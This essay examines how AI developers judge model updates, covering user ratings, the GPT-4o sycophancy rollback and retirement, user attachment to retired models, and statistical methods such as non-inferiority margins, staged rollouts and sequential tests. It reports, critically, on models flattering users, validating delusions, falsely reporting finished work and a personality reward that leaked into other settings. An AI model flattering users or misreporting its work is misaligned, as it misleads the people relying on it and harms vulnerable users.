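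Users are also good at catching bugs. Some Codex users reported that the model switched languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. Tibo and the Codex team traced this to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an employee could have used the tool for weeks without seeing it.

Even user retention helped in that investigation, because users dislike getting worse code. The team built models to predict hourly retention from factors such as the software version, the time of day and the hardware that handled the request. Older hardware looked slightly worse, and separate tests on each type of hardware showed the same, so the team took the older hardware out of service.

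User ratings are most reliable for faults that users would both notice and mind, such as code that fails to run or a reply that drifts into Korean. People often notice flattery but don't mind it. They would mind a confident mistake or a false report of finished work, but they often can't detect one. A developer therefore learns little about flattery or these hidden errors from high ratings, and has to rely on tests and on experts, even though experts have tastes of their own.

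### Better ways to ask

Cheng and colleagues urge developers to look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. One way is to ask users to rate an answer a week later, when they have acted on it and the pleasure of being praised has faded. For coding, a developer can learn much of this without a survey by checking, with permission, whether the code is still in the project by then.

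Feedback on personal advice is harder to interpret. If a model persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still think so a week later and rate the advice highly. It is therefore better to ask what happened afterwards, with a question like "Have the two of you spoken since?", than to ask "Was this advice helpful?" Because a friendship can end after good advice or survive bad advice, the answers are useful only in large numbers and in comparison with another version. A developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old model for a few weeks and ask them the same questions as users of the new one. The results would come too late for an emergency decision like the one in April 2025, but they could show whether an update that people liked at first had served them well.

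If only 2% of users ever press thumbs up or down, the developer learns very little about the other 98% by collecting more ratings. The developer can instead survey a random sample of all users. The sample can be small, since 400 replies give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. But if only one in four of the people selected replies, the results again reflect only those willing to respond. A sample this small would probably also miss the rarest harms. OpenAI has since begun searching conversations specifically for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

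Sorting complaints by type is the easiest of these remedies. For the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command to let users mark a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and describe it themselves. Engineers could then trace a report to the conversation and the exact hardware behind it, and they were soon working through more than 100 issues a day. Those categories suit a coding tool, but "bad result" would not separate a change of character from ordinary errors. To detect such a change, a developer would want labels such as "agreed with me too easily", "sounded surer than it should have", "said it had done something it hadn't" and "felt cold".

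### Telling a real regression from launch complaints

Some users will be unhappy with almost any new model. GPT-5.2 had been out for less than 24 hours when a Reddit user called it "Too corporate, too 'safe'" and a step backwards from 5.1, as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users*. Complaints on their own are weak evidence that the new model is worse, because people have to give up habits and prompts that worked, and satisfied users have less reason to post.

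Loud complaints are weak evidence that an update made the model worse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one update in five is worse, and users complain loudly after every bad update and 95% of good ones. Loud complaints then raise the probability that an update is bad from 20% to only about 21%. Now suppose many users independently describe the same specific fault after 60% of bad updates and 10% of good ones. Such reports raise the probability from 20% to 60%. Developers should therefore give more weight to whether users describe the same fault than to how angry they are.

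Persistent complaints are more likely to point to a real fault, because disappointment after a launch normally fades as people get used to the model, while a bug's effects last until someone fixes it. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic could not easily tell these reports from normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that by late August the reports had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation, which found three infrastructure bugs. But waiting meant that some users got bad answers for several weeks. A developer should also divide the number of complaints by the number of active users before interpreting a rise, because a popular launch brings in more people who might complain.

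Users are better at noticing a fault than at explaining it. In spring 2026, many speculated that Anthropic had deliberately "nerfed" Claude to save money or computing power (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). But Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints about Claude's coding tool came from three faults in the software around the model.

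The Codex investigation shows a good way to test such explanations. A small team spent a week thinking up possible causes and checking them one at a time. It reran its tests on successive versions of the software, on two months of prompt changes, and with web search turned on. It also found two stray newline characters in the text sent to the model. The team could easily have blamed these for the problem, but it analyzed them further and concluded that they did no harm.

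Tibo and the team found several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. They also found changes that had nothing to do with a new model. Users were connecting more external tools to Codex, and more sessions were long enough for the system to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which reduced accuracy each time. Users had complained that tasks took longer, although overall response times had improved. In a few of the conversations they sent in, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Users were describing a real problem, but rolling back the model would have fixed only part of it.

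### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew the same kind of complaint in September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese article from September 15, reports that users who were stunned by the model at launch complained a few days later that it had become stupider. It says Chinese-speaking users were affected most, with many switched to weaker models, while users elsewhere had trouble connecting. It attributes these problems to a shortage of computing power.

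The article is a weak source because it relies on forum posts and comes from a technology outlet's account on a platform where users upload their own material. According to its headline, OpenAI has begun working on a fix, but the article quotes no statement from the company. Its evidence is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, released that day, which some users said had helped a bit. People tend to expect an improvement from an update they have just installed, so these reports only weakly support even the claim that the app had been at fault.

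The article also recommends a web page meant to reveal which model a user is really talking to. The user gives Astra three challenges and pastes the answers into the page. The test relies on the fact that models are bad at producing random numbers and show characteristic patterns when they try. The idea is reasonable, but the article gives no error rate, three answers are not many, and a different reasoning setting might conceivably change the pattern. The people most likely to try the test already suspected a downgrade, so their results would not show how many users, if any, OpenAI had switched.

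Some of the early praise and the later complaints may also have come from different people, because OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and through the API. The later users had also read an announcement full of near-perfect benchmark scores, which are hard for a model to live up to in everyday use.

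The article shows that some users were unhappy and that a new version of the app came out, but not that Astra itself had changed, that OpenAI had moved anyone to a weaker model, or that computing power was short. The complaints could still have been right. In January 2026, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time by mistake, and users couldn't see this directly. OpenAI could have checked the rerouting claim in its own logs. Outsiders could have sent the same saved prompts from accounts inside and outside China, at the same settings, and compared the answers with those saved at launch. Even a clear difference would have pointed first to routing or settings, and none of the complaints in the article were about Astra's character.

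## What should a developer do when users want the old character back?

In August 2025 OpenAI had the opposite of its April problem when it replaced GPT-4o with a model that validated people less, and many users wanted the old one back.

### How GPT-4o left, came back and left again

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

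When OpenAI made everyone use GPT-5, including people who preferred GPT-4o or o3, complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a working routine, and others had lost something more personal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning", while an English-speaking user complained about the new model's ability, saying it struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

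OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users and kept GPT-5 as the default. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A developer can give users more time by delaying the old model's retirement, but they will still prefer its warmth for as long as the new model feels colder.

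On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could open the model menu, so that figure understates demand. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. If OpenAI based the figure on the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025, 0.1% was 800,000 people.

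Gizmochina (2026) reported that a petition to save GPT-4o passed 22,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It left the model in the API, so people could still use it by writing their own program or using an app someone else had built.

### Was the colder model better for people?

The evidence suggests that GPT-5 mostly handled mental health issues better than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues and gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, rather than just recommending a crisis hotline.

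Vasan's one serious reservation was that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That is a big gap, since some of the people GPT-4o harmed had talked to it for many hours a day. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT's heaviest users also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better. But GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, as someone grieving for GPT-4o might well do.

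The newspaper gave no scores for either comparison, so the size of the improvement is unclear. But an improvement is consistent with OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5's answers were far less sycophantic than GPT-4o's.

A model can become less validating without becoming less kind. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, notes that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless" although no published study had measured whether this was true. It concludes, as its title says, that empathy is not what changed. Some users who felt a loss of warmth may have missed how often the old model agreed with them.

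### The pressure to warm GPT-5 up

By mid-October Sam Altman was ready to accommodate the unhappy users. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company also let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly.

The same month, Nick Turley issued the "Code Orange", complaining that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" in the announcement.

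Turley's complaint could mean two things. GPT-5 may have been stiff and tiresome in ways unrelated to safety, in which case OpenAI was right to fix it. Or people may have returned less often because the model had stopped telling them they were right, which would make the drop a consequence of the improvement. A usage figure can't show which explanation is correct. Breaking it down by task might help, because people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets have little reason to miss validation. If they were also returning less often, stiffness would be the more likely explanation.

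GPT-5.1 followed in November. Neowin's *GPT-5.1 is now rolling out with a 'warmer' personality* described its personality as warmer and more playful. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped both this model and GPT-5.2. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 with thinking modes for smarter, warmer, candid, quirky chat* reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the company had to be "vigilant" about people becoming attached to its models.

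Some users then found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar. Others grew so fond of it that they protested when OpenAI retired it on March 11, 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, one of them called GPT-5.2 "soulless" and threatened to cancel. Someone replied sympathetically that a forum thread could not reverse a retirement.

OpenAI made a later model warmer partly for people who missed GPT-4o, and within four months people were mourning that model too. This suggests that people protest partly because they are losing the model they are used to, whatever its character. A developer who adds warmth after each protest may never satisfy the protesters, and will have to check each time that the change hasn't also added flattery.

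### The case for bringing an old model back

People had built their work around GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, in which users described learning the model's quirks and designing whole processes around its output. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

This strongly supports notice and a period of overlap, but only weakly supports keeping a model forever, because most people can move their work if they have time. OpenAI already lets Enterprise and Edu workspaces turn on certain older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. If a task still goes worse on the new model after the transition, the user has found a loss of ability, which the developer can test for and repair.

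The personal loss is harder to address. Of the #Keep4o posts, 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one. The people posting were campaigners, so the share among ordinary users is surely much lower. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that model updates and loss made up 16.73% of the discussion in a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that this grief has no equivalent in human life. The separation is abrupt and total, it happens to every user on the same day, and other people don't recognise it as a loss. Users who expect to be mocked may play down their distress, in which case the developer's checks after release won't detect it.

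Users' grief shows how much the removal hurts them, but it is not evidence that the relationship was good for them. Keeping the old model open to everyone would also let more people become attached to it, so its eventual retirement would hurt more people. A developer could avoid this by restoring the old model only for people who already used it.

Another argument is that adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI invokes it when it writes of "treating adults like adults", and its staff were already debating it in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Many users had fallen in love with their Replikas. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that after the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".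 Some employees thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Respect for adults' choices is a good reason to let them pick a chatty assistant over a dry one, since they can see what they are getting. Sycophancy is different because users can't tell which compliments are false. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described flattering chatbots as objective. A developer who offers an old model to give users a choice should at least state its known fault next to its name. OpenAI could have told subscribers that GPT-4o scored almost three times as badly as GPT-5's everyday model on its sycophancy test. Some would have chosen it anyway, but their choice would have been better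 informed.

### The case against

Users may be attached to the old character because of what was wrong with it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people so strongly that they fight its retirement. This is plausible for GPT-4o, because the version in use that summer was the one OpenAI had restored in its April rollback, and it still flattered people.

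But this argument goes too far if it treats every plea to keep a model as a symptom, because then no user could give a valid reason for wanting it. People also missed GPT-4o for its creative writing, and some of them may have been right about that.

A developer who suspects that users miss the old model's flattery could show them unlabelled answers from both versions. Half the prompts would invite flattery, such as a request for an opinion on the user's own poem, and half would not, such as a request for a bedtime story about a lighthouse. Users who prefer the old model only on the prompts that invite flattery probably miss the praise, while those who prefer it on both kinds probably miss its style.

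The other objection is that the harm falls heavily on a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population.

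Making the old model optional exposes fewer people to it, but the most vulnerable users could be among those who keep using it. Suppose a product has 100,000 users, 100 of them at serious risk, and 1,000 people choose the old model, including 50 of those at risk. One in 20 of the old model's users is then at serious risk, compared with one in 1,000 across the whole product. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones for GPT-4o. A developer that keeps an old model for users who prefer it should find out how many of them are at serious risk, and should monitor that group more closely than everyone else.

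Removing the model can hurt the same people, so a retirement date alone isn't enough for them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of AI companion communities, found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. Users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it. OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 helped people who had received no warning, but it also showed them that a retirement could be undone, which may have made the second one harder to accept. A developer that restores a model should therefore announce an end date at the same time. OpenAI could have done so then and used the months before the second retirement to help people leave on their own terms.

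### Can users choose a harmful trait?

As a compromise, OpenAI kept the old model for a while and gave the new one adjustable personalities. ChatGPT now has base styles such as Friendly, and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Settings like these work well for differences of taste, but they help less when someone misses a particular model. In its advice on model changes, OpenAI argues that earlier conversations and personal details users have shared can carry over and provide continuity. Some users do manage this, with elaborate rituals for moving a companion to a new model. But one member of the Reddit community wrote that what they wanted made it "almost impossible to transfer them to GPT-5".

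Anyone who went back to GPT-4o for its warmth also got its sycophancy and its poorer handling of distress, because an old model comes with all its traits. The developer can add some safeguards outside the model, such as passing a conversation to the newer model when the user seems to be in crisis. Users would dislike losing their companion when they most wanted it, but that is still better than having the weaker model continue the conversation.

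A personality setting gives the developer more control if it changes only the tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not itself make people more convinced they were right, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm made it less accurate. The developer should therefore run its tests for sycophancy, calibration and crisis handling on every setting, and withdraw any that does clearly worse than the default. It should also retest the default after adding a new personality, since the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy setting led the model to mention goblins to users who had never selected that setting.

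The developer's published specification should partly determine where tone ends and substance begins. As of March 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec required an explicit request before the model set truthfulness aside, and a user who chooses "Friendly" from a menu has not asked to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant. If a user does ask for uncritical encouragement, perhaps before a job interview, the model can reasonably provide it for that conversation. Offering it as a permanent setting would be reckless, because it would still apply when the user asked about stopping their medication.

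### The retirement of GPT-5.6

Users began protesting again in November 2026. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 on December 23 and has made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT, and that users complained on X about losing their favourite model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior and quotes the reaction "this is painful".

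OpenAI has handled the timing better than it did with GPT-4o, giving users about four weeks' notice this time, compared with none in August 2025 and 15 days in early 2026. But it communicated poorly. On its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which already mentions GPT-6.2, the company assured users that the GPT-6 rollout "does not retire older selectable models". That may have been strictly accurate, since it concerned GPT-6 and not its successor, but a subscriber who read it and kept building on GPT-5.6 would still feel misled.

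The case for keeping GPT-5.6 a little longer is in one way stronger than it was for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not withdrawn or replaced GPT-5.6 over a fault in its character. In August 2026 the company adjusted the model to make its tone more consistent between quick answers and longer reasoning. An extra month or two of overlap would take computing power and engineers' time, but OpenAI would not knowingly be exposing anyone to a sycophantic model.

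The protests are not evidence that GPT-6.2 has a worse character. By "inferior," the protesters could mean its tone, its answers or just its unfamiliarity, and they are the people who liked GPT-5.6 best. OpenAI still has time before December 23, while both models are in service, to ask them which tasks GPT-6.2 does worse and to run both models on those tasks.

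## How large must a change be to justify a reversal?

If OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same tasks, GPT-6.2 would almost certainly do worse on some of them. The same is true of nearly any update. A developer therefore has to decide how much worse is too much, preferably before anyone sees the results and starts arguing for a launch.

### Averages, weighted scores and vetoes

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on an update. Nineteen scores rise by 1 point each, and the score for avoiding sycophancy falls by 15. The average change is

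(19 × 1 − 15) ÷ 20 = +0.2

The average improves even though the model flatters people far more. It would keep improving until the sycophancy score had fallen by 19 points.

The developer could give sycophancy more weight. If it gets weight w and the other tests share the rest equally, the overall change is (1 − w) × 1 − w × 15, or 1 − 16w, which is negative when w exceeds 6.25%. Equal weighting gives sycophancy 5%, so raising its weight to 7% would reverse the verdict, and it is hard to defend either figure over the other. A weight of 30% would make the overall change clearly negative in this case, but at that weight, gains averaging 6.5 points on the other tests would still outweigh the 15-point loss.

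*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify judges a change on several metrics instead of a single score. The company ships the change only if at least one success metric has clearly improved, every "guardrail" metric has stayed within a set limit, no metric has significantly deteriorated, and the experiment was sound. Gains on other metrics can't make up for breaking a guardrail.

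A veto is crude because it blocks a huge improvement as readily as a trivial one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, sensibly suggest a weighted sum for harms that can reasonably be priced, such as wasted staff time or a refund issued in error. For severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, they suggest a fixed limit on the probability. The developer then compares the sums only for systems that stay within the limits.

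Sycophancy falls on both sides of that division, since overpraising a poem does little harm while endorsing a delusion can do a great deal. A developer could include the first in the weighted sum and treat the second as grounds for a veto, but only if it tests them separately. The testing tool built by Hossain and colleagues supports this by marking each check as either blocking or a warning. It blocked an update to their text classifier over failures on inputs with extra spaces, despite the large rise in accuracy.

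### The non-inferiority margin

A veto needs a number. The usual one is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the developer will accept on a measure in exchange for gains elsewhere. Because any measurement is uncertain, the developer should compare the margin with the upper confidence bound on the worsening, and ship only if

estimated worsening + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the margin, the largest acceptable increase in flattery, is 2 percentage points, and the old version flatters on 10% of test prompts and the new one on 11%. With 1,000 separate prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is then 1 + 1.645 × 1.4, or about 3.3 points, so the developer should hold the update. With 10,000 prompts each, the bound falls to 1.7 points and the developer can ship it. Giving both versions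 the same prompts usually narrows the uncertainty further.

Many teams use a weaker rule and ship unless a test finds significant harm. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the 1-point worsening is not significant, so they would ship the update. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this rule with the non-inferiority rule for an update that worsens a score by 0.20, when the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A team using the weaker rule would release the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% under the non-inferiority rule. The weaker rule also lets a team improve its chances of launching by collecting less data.

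Correcting for many tests makes the weaker rule even less likely to detect harm, because each test then requires stronger evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update with 32 categories of task, one of which had worsened beyond its limit. The weaker rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. The excess harm was tiny, so the 99.7% figure does not show how often the weaker rule would miss serious harm.

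Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by chance. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o before choosing HH, the update it withdrew in April 2025. A developer that chooses among many versions should pick its favourite on one set of data and test it on another.

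A reversal rule has to allow some margin for worse results. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which covers automatic updates to AI agents used in credit decisions, lets an update lose up to 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right, because random variation alone will turn some correct answers wrong. But even a margin of 0.05 can be too loose. OpenAI's everyday GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on the company's offline sycophancy test, so with that margin the next update could nearly double the score without being reversed.

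Small losses also add up. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year. If each had worsened sycophancy by 1.5 points, all five could have passed a 2-point margin while the total reached 7.5. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a diagnostic model with two measures of accuracy and a margin of 5 points on each. Every proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version eventually let both measures fall well below their starting values.

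Their remedy was to compare each update with every version approved before it. This would have mattered for HH because its predecessor, GG, already flattered people, so comparing HH with GG alone would have made GG's sycophancy the baseline.

### How small trials miss rare harm

Before running a trial, a developer should work out how many people it needs. To compare the rates of some event in two equal groups, the usual approximation is

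n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For side-by-side preferences tested against an even split, there is only one group, and n is about 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ (p − 0.5)².

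| Change to detect | Size of trial |
|---|---|
| Users prefer the new version 52% of the time instead of 50% | 4,900 comparisons |
| A harm rises from 0.15% to 0.30% of users | 15,700 users per group |
| A harm rises from 0.01% to 0.02% of users | 235,000 users per group |

A trial with 5,000 users in each group could easily show that people like an update but be far too small to show that it had doubled the rate of a serious harm. The same dashboard would then show a significant gain in user approval and "no significant change" in the harm.

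Making the trial bigger isn't always acceptable. When a rare harm doubles in frequency, the formula simplifies to about 23.5 ÷ p₁ users per group. The new version then harms about 23.5 more people in its group than the old version would, however rare the harm is. The information is worth that many bad recipes, but nobody should plan a trial that needs two dozen extra psychotic episodes to reach a conclusion.

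Developers can detect a change with fewer conversations if they test the model on difficult ones. If the old version fails 20% of them and the new one 40%, about 80 conversations per version are enough to show the difference. But such a test doesn't measure how often the problem will arise in use.

Two newer methods are meant to estimate that before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a model will misbehave after launch, using conversations like those it will have with users. Its experiments used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series. This method still counts misbehaviour directly, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct counting has limited resolution for very rare behaviour.

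In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing a bad response and track the highest probabilities they find. These rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers could extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling real ones, which is hard to ensure for the strange conversations that matter most.

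### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

The 0.15% in the table comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, 2025. The company gave these initial estimates:

| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
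| Possible suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |

OpenAI counted only users who showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Its count of messages also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of OpenAI's more than 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

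These figures count signs that users showed. They do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill or suicidal anyway. They also do not measure how well the model responded. After an update, the model could respond to those people much worse while the 0.07% figure stayed the same, and a developer watching only that figure would miss the decline.

The rate of bad answers within these conversations is more useful for judging an update. OpenAI's October update reduced this rate by an estimated 65 to 80%. On a difficult offline test of mental health conversations, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

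The measurements are also noisy. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that its system catches enough real cases, and the clinicians who judged responses agreed only 71–77% of the time. False positives make a real change harder to detect. Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users, half of them wrongly. If the number of real cases doubles, the flagged share rises only to 0.225%, and detecting that takes about 52,000 users per group, instead of the 15,700 needed if every flag were correct.

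### The cost of keeping and the cost of reverting

Once an update is live, the developer also has to consider how long a proper fix will take. Suppose, in invented units, that keeping a faulty update does 50 units of harm a day. Reverting loses 25 units of benefit a day, because users lose the update's improvements, and costs 200 units once for the engineering work and disruption. If a fix is D days away, the totals are

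keep: 50 × D

revert: 25 × D + 200

Reverting is better when 25 × D is more than 200, which means the fix is more than 8 days away. In general, the break-even point is 200 ÷ (daily harm − 25) days, so it depends heavily on the harm estimate.

| Harm per day | Reverting is better if the fix is more than |
|---|---|
| 20 units | Never better |
| 30 units | 40 days away |
| 50 units | 8 days away |
| 100 units | 2.7 days away |

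Using the most likely harm can give the wrong answer. Suppose the update has a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm a day and a 10% chance of doing 320. Going by the most likely figure, the developer would never revert. But the average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 320 = 50 units a day, and by that figure the developer should revert if the fix is more than 8 days away.

The developer may do better to investigate before reverting. With a fix 12 days away, reverting at once means a loss of 500 units. If one day of investigation would reveal the true harm for certain, the developer could wait a day and revert only in the bad case, for an expected loss of about 296 units. But in the bad case users would suffer 320 units of harm during that day, and some of it may be permanent.

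The developer can give permanent harm more weight. If 10 of the original 50 daily units are irreversible and each of those is counted five times, the daily total rises to 90 and the break-even point falls from 8 days to about 3. But the multiplier is arbitrary, and no sensible multiplier makes it acceptable to trade deaths against better code. For such harm, the fixed limit that Abbas and colleagues propose is better than adding up harms and benefits. If the update probably exceeds that limit and the old version doesn't, the developer should revert even if a fix is close.

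A developer can only estimate when a fix will be ready. One who expects it in 7 days would keep the update, but if the fix takes 14 days, the loss from keeping the update is 700 units, compared with 550 from reverting. In April 2025 OpenAI did not yet fully understand what had gone wrong with GPT-4o, so it had little basis for promising a quick fix, and that alone was a good reason to revert.

### Staged rollout

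A developer can find out what an update does with much less risk by giving it to a few users first. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system designed at Uber. In its example, the share of users with a new feature rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with one day at each stage. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. Algorithms continuously monitor both groups to determine whether to extend the rollout, stay at the current stage or revert. If they detect a significant difference, the system alerts the developers, and either the developers or the system can turn the feature off.

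Teams run A/B tests to learn whether a feature is successful and staged rollouts to learn whether it is breaking something. Zhao and colleagues recommend a staged rollout even after a good A/B result, because the test may have included too few people from some groups.

What each stage can reveal depends on how many users the product has. The Uber schedule would work as follows for an assistant with a million users, given the sample sizes above.

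| Share with the update | Users with the update | Enough to detect 0.15% doubling? | Enough to detect 0.01% doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | No | No |
| 5% | 50,000 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 200,000 | Yes | Not quite |
| 50% | 500,000 | Yes | Yes |

The developer can't reliably detect the rarest harm until half the users have the update. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so releasing an update to 1% of them would have reached about 8 million people, easily enough for either comparison. OpenAI could have detected quite rare harms early if it was measuring them.

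The choice of measures is the main limit on this method. Zhao and colleagues tracked measures such as successful logins, orders and crashes. If OpenAI had released HH in stages and watched only ratings and return rates, it would have seen good numbers and had reason to speed up. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A crash shows up in seconds, but emotional dependence may take weeks to develop, so one-day stages would miss it.

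### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

During a staged rollout, the team will look at the results many times. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further look raises that chance, because random variation could cross the significance threshold at any of them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls the results of ordinary tests "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring a test.

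In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon measured how often repeated testing gives a false alarm, using simulated surveys where the true difference was zero. They tested the data after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test gave a false alarm at least once in about 35% of the simulations. Each test reused most of the earlier data, which kept the rate well below that of 241 independent tests, where a false alarm would have been almost certain.

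Sequential tests solve this by demanding stronger evidence. One kind keeps a running score that works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the update is doing harm. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check as often as it likes and raise an alarm only when the score E reaches 20:

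P(E ever reaches 20, if there is no harm) ≤ 1/20

In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, sequential tests kept false alarms below 5%. They are less sensitive than ordinary tests at any given sample size: in a real survey of 18,021 respondents, 24 of 27 effects were distinguishable from zero with the ordinary method and 20 with the sequential method. But sequential tests can stop early when an effect is large. When the true effect was twice the size the researchers had planned for, the tests needed about 65% fewer people on average. Stopping early also means that a harmful update hurts fewer users.

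Netflix runs sequential tests when it releases software to a small group of users first. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests have caught bugs and slowdowns. The method can compare the whole distribution of results as well as the average, so it would help detect faults that badly affect only a few users.

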